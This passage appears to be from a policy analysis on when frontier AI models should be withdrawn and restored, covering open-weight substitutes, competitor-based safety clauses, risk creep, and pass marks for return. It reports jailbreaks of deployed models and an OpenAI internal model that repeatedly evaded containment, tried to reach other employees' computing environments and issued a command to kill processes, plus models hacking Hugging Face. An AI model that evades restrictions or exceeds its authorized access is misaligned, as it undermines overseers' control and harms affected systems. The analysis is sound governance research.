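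A competitor can also withdraw a substitute model that it hosts, but an open-weight substitute remains available permanently. Several groups have measured how far the best open models trail closed ones.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
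| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short hacking tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. AISI warned that these results don't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

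The later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. The American developer that the House chairmen cited found a smaller gap, with GLM-5.3 about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. The findings may differ partly because Epoch combines many benchmarks, while the developer was reporting on one skill.

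A gap in months also can't go into the formula unadjusted, because an older model may already do everything a particular attacker needs, and an attacker may do better with a weaker model that never refuses. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible weapons uses. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model helped develop exploits but appeared potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models.

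The open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Price would therefore not stop many attackers from switching, though setting up an unfamiliar model might.

Most of the organizations that supplied this evidence have something to gain from it. Anthropic wanted its model restored, so it had reason to show that the jailbreak revealed nothing new. It also benefits commercially when people believe that Mythos is far ahead. Both claims can be true, because the first concerns what Amazon extracted and the second concerns what the model can do without safeguards. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls and may prefer to find American models ahead of Chinese ones. AISI and Epoch AI don't sell models, but Epoch took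 many of its scores from the developers' publications.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several developers have written marginal risk into their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues reviewed the 13 frameworks published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to what competitors' models can do.

| Framework | What the text allows | Conditions |
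|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | If a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | If a competitor does so without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Four conditions, described below |
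| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Lower security for a model not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | The other models have weaker security |
| Meta | A model is critical only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" | None stated for the comparison |
| Microsoft | Judge the help a model gives beyond "currently available tools and information" | Open-weight models count as available |
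| Amazon | Judge help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Unclear whether other models count |

OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. The company must first confirm rigorously that a competitor has released such a model. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The clause is apparently still in force, because OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

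Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with the government. Under the broader clause in the table, added in October 2024, Anthropic could weaken its safeguards in response to a careless competitor. The current policy ties some promises to what competitors do, so careful competitors can lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards.

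A developer could use the reasoning in these clauses to justify keeping a dangerous model available, although the clauses mostly concern safeguards and thresholds and none of the quoted passages mentions withdrawal. Suppose two companies have released equally dangerous models, and each applies Meta's definition. Each finds that an attacker could use the other's model, so the harm would occur without its own. Neither model then counts as critical, although either would if it were the only one.

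A company that relies on such a clause also has to judge a competitor's model from outside. It may overestimate what the model can do because it believes the competitor's advertising, or underestimate the model's safeguards because the competitor keeps some of them secret. Either mistake can lead the company to accept weaker protection. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models, and that commercial pressure makes these mistakes more likely.

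*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes an earlier attempt to discourage such exceptions. In 2023, METR suggested that a developer might carry on despite unsafe conditions if its competitors posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to stop them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, now doubts that such an announcement would alarm anyone. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it instead has to compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

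### A baseline that keeps rising

The main objection to comparing a model with its competitors is that the comparison gets easier to pass with each release. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 percent chance of success without AI, and developers accept any model that raises that chance by less than 0.5 percentage points over existing models. If each new model adds 0.3 points, every release passes. After ten releases, the attacker's chance is 3.5 percent, seven times the original. If developers had compared each model with the world without AI, the second release would have failed because it would have been 0.6 points above that baseline.

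The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges this problem in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) and calls it "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that measuring new models against existing ones could let total risk grow exponentially. It particularly opposes judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies use different baselines, so total risk can rise unnoticed.

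Safety standards could also fall suddenly. If one company drops its safeguards, all the others could have grounds to do the same, and the least responsible developer would then set the standard for the industry. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aircraft company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more people. Aviation and nuclear regulators use fixed limits instead. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, US rules state that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

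Passengers can avoid a dangerous airline by flying with a safe one, but a hospital can be attacked with any company's model, so the comparison with aviation is imperfect. Biological research is a closer parallel. If many laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, and people in that field sometimes reason this way. But they work under strict government oversight, which AI developers mostly don't have.

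Developers could avoid much of the problem by choosing a baseline and keeping it. Some already do this when they define a threshold. In the excerpts collected by METR, OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as the comparison for novel chemical and biological weapons. A competitor's release doesn't change any of these baselines. OpenAI can still use its clause about competitors to weaken the safeguards it applies once a model crosses the threshold. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

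The Frontier Model Forum also points out that a fixed baseline might force a careful developer to hold back a model while others offered the same abilities with weaker protection. In the example of the ten releases, the company that refused to make the second one would have lost customers without stopping the other nine. Anthropic makes essentially this argument for no longer promising to act alone, and it is persuasive when the substitutes really are as good and their makers won't stop.

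Courts may still hold a developer liable for harm that similar models would have caused anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. A developer that recognized a danger, added safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had none would also struggle to claim it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

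### What a few months' delay can buy

If open-weight models catch up within about six months, a withdrawal may only postpone the danger. The delay still has some value if defenders use it. Suppose they fix a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After six months, they will have fixed 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent, of the systems that were vulnerable at the start. A substitute available by then may be as good as the withdrawn model, but attackers using it would have about half as many targets.

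AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare. Switching a model off for everybody would waste part of that benefit, because defenders would lose the tool they need to find and fix flaws. A developer can avoid this by cutting off the public but keeping access for vetted security teams. Anthropic's Glasswing program limited access in this way from the start.

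The time gained before the next dangerous model is useful only if security fixes reach people before attackers can exploit the flaws. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could study fixes that had been published for the Firefox browser but hadn't yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases at about $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Each fix had, in effect, shown attackers where to look. Unless software makers shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it, a longer delay before the next dangerous model would do less for their users.

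Patching does little against some dangers. A bank could probably update its software in six months, but that would not be enough time to make a population immune to a new pathogen. A withdrawal would still spare the public six months of exposure, which matters if an attack in that period could kill many people.

### Withdrawing similar models together

Withdrawing a model prevents much more misuse if the makers of the best substitutes withdraw them too. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models, each with 1,000 misusers, and each misuser has a 2 percent chance of success. The next-best model gives them a 1 percent chance, and the other assumptions are the same as before.

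| Models withdrawn | Total successes | Prevented by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | – |
| The first only | 37 | 3 |
| Both | 18 | 19 |

Both companies did the same thing, but the first withdrawal prevents only 3 successes and the second prevents 19, because after the second there is no equally good model left to switch to. If each company counts only what it could achieve by withdrawing its model while the other's stays available, both will find a benefit of 3 and may decide that withdrawing isn't worthwhile, even though withdrawing both models would prevent 22. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of this trap, in which each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

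An agreement to withdraw models has to cover the ones attackers would switch to. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic's tests suggest that removing the ability described in Amazon's report would have required withdrawing models from at least three developers, and one of those models was already public. For a Mythos-level ability, far fewer companies would have had to take part. Open-weight models limit what any agreement can achieve, because attackers can always fall back on the best one already released.

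Companies also have legal reasons to be cautious about joint withdrawals, since competitors that agree to take products off the market may look like a cartel restricting supply. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial, and explores how US policy could allow such cooperation. Its examples are joint testing and information sharing, which are less drastic than a joint withdrawal, but companies would need both to find out whether their models have the same dangerous ability.

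Karnofsky doubts that companies would voluntarily hold back together. He rejects the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which all sides would prefer to cooperate if they could trust one another. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see another developer's pause as an opportunity. Such a company might refuse to withdraw its model and advertise to the customers the others had lost. The other companies' withdrawals could still lower risk if the holdout's model was less useful to attackers.

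A government can solve both problems by ordering every developer with a comparable model to act at once. No developer gains an advantage, and no private agreement is needed. The US order of June 2026 applied only to Anthropic, even though Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Anthropic afterwards called for rules that apply equally to all leading developers and offered to work on a shared, initially voluntary standard for testing and security. It had an obvious interest in equal treatment. But a common standard would also let a regulator identify which other models had the same ability before deciding which developers to include.

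## Deciding to withdraw a model and to bring it back

Developers and regulators usually have to decide whether to withdraw a model before anyone knows how dangerous it is. People may get hurt if they wait for proof and the danger is real, while acting on a false alarm cuts off customers unnecessarily. It often makes sense to act on evidence that falls well short of proof, because a developer can reverse a mistaken withdrawal within days but can't reverse a harm such as an epidemic.

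### A false alarm against a missed danger

How much evidence is enough to justify withdrawal depends on what withdrawal would cost and how much harm the model could do. Suppose withdrawing a model costs its developer and customers $20 million a day, and leaving it available does an average of $500 million of harm a day if the danger is real. Withdrawal is then better than doing nothing if the chance that the danger is real is above 20 ÷ 500, or 4 percent.

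Suppose the developer can also restrict the model, for instance by sending risky questions to an older one. This costs $1 million a day and prevents 80 percent of the harm. The table shows the average daily cost of each choice, in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the danger is real | Do nothing | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 10% | 50 | 11 | 20 |
| 30% | 150 | 31 | 20 |

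Restricting the model is the cheapest choice when the chance of danger is between 0.25 and 19 percent. A developer that has prepared a good restriction can therefore avoid many withdrawals and investigate while the restriction is in place. At a 10 percent chance of danger, a ten-day investigation costs an average of $110 million with the restriction and $500 million without it.

The figures are invented, and real estimates would be very rough. An epidemic, for example, could do so much harm that even a small chance of one would justify withdrawal. If attackers could easily switch to a similar model, withdrawal would prevent less harm, so the developer would need stronger evidence to justify it.

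False alarms also do harm later, because staff who see too many stop treating alarms as emergencies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown. They warn that setting the threshold too high could be catastrophic. In one of their examples, a developer finds evidence that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting and moves everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model until it has fixed the problem.

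Some failures do their damage before people can meet to decide on a response. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic responses for dangers that develop too fast for people to handle, and human judgment for those that no preset trigger covers.

### Who decides and what they stand to lose

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on deployment, but OpenAI's governance framework doesn't name who would order a withdrawal. Executives who withdraw a model have a lot to lose. Their company gives up revenue while the model is off, and some customers may move to a competitor for good. The company's reputation may also suffer when other companies' products that rely on the model break. A public warning that the model was dangerous could become evidence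 in a lawsuit over earlier harm.

Competition makes it riskier for a company to hold back when others don't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August after finding that Astra, an unreleased model, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had repeated that it saw no need for a slowdown because its protections were strong enough. Both companies were preparing to go public, an especially bad time to fall behind a competitor.

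A company also bears a much larger share of the cost of a withdrawal than of the harm the withdrawal prevents. In the example above, suppose the company loses $15 million of the $20 million that the withdrawal costs each day. If it left a dangerous model running, it would pay for 5 percent of the harm, or $25 million a day, through lawsuits and lost business. If it considered only its own losses and could not restrict the model instead, it would withdraw the model once the chance of danger passed 60 percent (15 ÷ 25), compared with 4 percent for society as a whole.

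Companies could narrow that gap by sharing the losses from withdrawals. O'Brien and colleagues point to the protection and indemnity clubs through which shipowners jointly insure one another against large claims. If a similar club paid 80 percent of the company's losses, its $15 million loss would fall to $3 million, and the company would withdraw the model at a 12 percent chance of danger. Making the company liable for half of the harm would lower that threshold further, to 6 percent. Being insured might lead club members to take less care before release, so the club would need rules on who could join and when it would pay.

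Another approach is to let more people stop the model. Toyota gave every worker on its production line a cord that could halt production, and Amazon lets customer service staff pull a product from sale after reports of defects. An AI developer could give its on-duty security staff the same power over a model. Some of them would probably hesitate to cut off millions of customers, so the company would have to promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm raised in good faith.

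Medical trials go further and give outsiders some of the power. When a participant in a COVID-19 vaccine trial fell ill, the investigator had to tell the company running the trial, which then had to inform the US Food and Drug Administration and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. After investigating, the board recommended restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting it slowly with more tests, and regulators reviewed that advice. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this process can be cumbersome. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

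An AI safety board could work in much the same way if its members had no financial interest in the model and could see the developer's test results. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has part of this role but doesn't make the final decision about a model.

### Setting a higher bar for return

Stopping a model and restarting it can require different approval. A company could let one engineer stop a model but require an outside reviewer to agree before anyone restarts it.

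O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. They suggest that outside auditors help test the repair, and that the developer retire the model permanently if no repair is reliable enough. But they don't specify how high the bar should be, and they list the requirements for return among questions for further research.

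AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed two thresholds, one for stopping and a stricter one for resuming. One reason for the stricter threshold is that a model can pass a test by chance. Suppose a developer withdraws a model because 5 percent of jailbreak attempts succeed. It tests its repair with 200 attempts and will bring the model back if no more than 10 (5 percent) succeed. Even if the repair did nothing, the model would pass about 58 percent of the time. Given three tries, it would pass at least once about 93 percent of the time. If the limit were two successes (1 percent), a model with a useless repair would pass a single test less than once in 400 times.

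The proposal still doesn't specify what counts as safe enough for each dangerous ability, and developers' frameworks have the same gap. They typically require a company to reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level, which critics call circular because the company itself decides what is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the framework's critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard, but it doesn't define that standard. The main exception is protecting the model's weights, for which RAND has set out five security levels based on the kinds of attacker each should stop.

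### Two returns in 2026

The US government lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

Anthropic committed to giving the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assigning technical staff to help test both. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for them to test, and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic was already doing some of this work.

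Most of these terms concern future models and jailbreaks. Only the new classifier dealt directly with the technique Amazon had reported. CAISI tested the classifier, but neither Anthropic nor Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced what score it had to reach or what kind of jailbreak would bring the controls back.

In August, a group of senators asked the administration what standards it uses to decide when a model's risks justify limiting customers' access to it or its continued deployment. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. They argued that clear standards would preserve companies' incentives to build American models while still letting the government act quickly against real risks.

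OpenAI paused access to a different model without any government order. The model could work on its own for long periods, and only a limited group inside the company was using it. It had repeatedly got around restrictions meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned these failures into new tests, then trained the model to retain instructions better during long jobs. The company also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions, because steps that look harmless one by one can add up to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the job and alert the user.

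Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of its unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI did not publish how many situations it tested, what share of the actions the safeguards caught, or how it defined low severity.

Some of those judgments are debatable. In one case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. Little harm resulted, partly by luck. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model might not repeat an action in a replay, so a replay without trouble is weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

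Still, the company brought the model back cautiously, restoring only limited internal access and continuing to monitor it. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. A public release would need much better evidence than this internal one, which the company could have paused again without disrupting outside customers if something had gone wrong.

| | Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI's internal model |
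|---|---|---|
| Who required the stop | US government | OpenAI |
| Main test before return | New classifier against the reported jailbreak | Replays of earlier misbehavior |
| Who tested | Anthropic and CAISI | OpenAI |
| Published pass mark | None | None |
| Access at first | General public on Anthropic's own services | Limited internal use |
| Announced date for a new review | None | None |

OpenAI published its account on July 20, weeks after it had begun restoring access and too late for outsiders to comment on the decision. The next day, it disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026). The hack happened during a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off. If a model's return depends on a safeguard, the developer should also specify whether the safeguard has to run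 during internal tests.

### Senator Van Hollen's request

Outsiders may think a model should be withdrawn when its developer doesn't. An early test of whether they can start a withdrawal came after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to cross its critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI initially limited the model to businesses so they could address vulnerabilities.

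A week later, on September 10, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, a report by the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, he was concerned that it was harder to tell what GPT-6 Astra was doing by reading its written reasoning than it had been with earlier models. He also cited tests showing that the model could carry out cyberattacks.

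Van Hollen asked OpenAI to publish the risk standard it had used to approve the release and to say whether it had tested the model with government agencies. He also asked whether there had been more security incidents like the one at Hugging Face. If OpenAI couldn't show that its models were monitorable enough, he wrote, it should immediately stop offering them to the public. He asked for a reply by September 17.

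On September 29, twelve days after that deadline, Van Hollen posted that he was "still waiting for answers to key questions". *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026) reproduced the post on the discussion site Drudge Retort. No reply appears to have become public since, and there is no public sign that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6 Astra because of the letter.

Van Hollen was responding to OpenAI's decision not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, noted that the decision followed his letter, but that doesn't mean the letter caused it. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Van Hollen welcomed the decision but objected that without mandatory standards,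 the public was "just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing".

OpenAI replied on August 31 to a House letter about the Hugging Face incident. In a follow-up published by his office, Representative Casar complained that giving hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access was "not public release". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked the company in October to keep its pause on models in place until independent oversight existed.

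These letters put some public pressure on OpenAI, but they could not force it to reconsider a release. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 led to a shutdown within about a day because it reached officials who could issue an order. An outsider's chances of getting a model withdrawn therefore depend less on how serious the concern is than on who is willing to act on it. A developer could improve those chances by promising to publish a reasoned answer to any serious withdrawal request within, say, two weeks.

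### Writing a usable return condition

Van Hollen asked OpenAI to show that its models were monitorable enough, but "enough", like "acceptable", is hard to judge unless somebody defines it. A usable condition for bringing a model back would specify the test, who will run it, the score needed to pass and the date of the next review.

Suppose a developer withdraws a model because a jailbreak got it to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. On the same day, the developer could announce that an outside body such as Britain's AI Security Institute will attack the repaired model 3,000 times. The testers would use the original jailbreak and altered versions the developer hasn't seen, on every platform that will offer the model. The model could return only if every attack failed. The testers would repeat the test 30 days after the return and then every three months. If an attack succeeded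 or a scheduled test was missed, the developer would withdraw the model again.

The pass mark determines how many attempts the test needs. If one attempt in 1,000 would succeed on average, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If all 3,000 attempts fail, that is therefore good evidence that the true success rate is below 0.1 percent, at least for attacks like those tested. If the test had only 300 attempts and all failed, it would support a limit of only about 1 percent. That limit might be low enough if the risk is that the model writes spam, but not if the model could help start an epidemic.

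A developer can set the pass mark for a model's return on the day it withdraws the model, before it knows how well its repair will score. It then can't lower the mark to fit a disappointing result without everyone noticing. Developers argue that they can't choose safeguards in advance for dangers they don't yet understand, but by the day of a withdrawal the developer knows at least roughly what went wrong. It can publish the pass mark without revealing the jailbreak, and the testers can keep their altered versions of the jailbreak secret so that the developer doesn't simply train the model to pass.

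The tester should have no stake in the result. CAISI is independent of Anthropic but not of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Fable 5, so officials could have had reasons to want a particular result. A second tester would help, especially if either one could block the model's return.

The review date matters because a repair that stops every attack at first may fail within six months. Attackers keep learning, and better software can make the model itself more capable.
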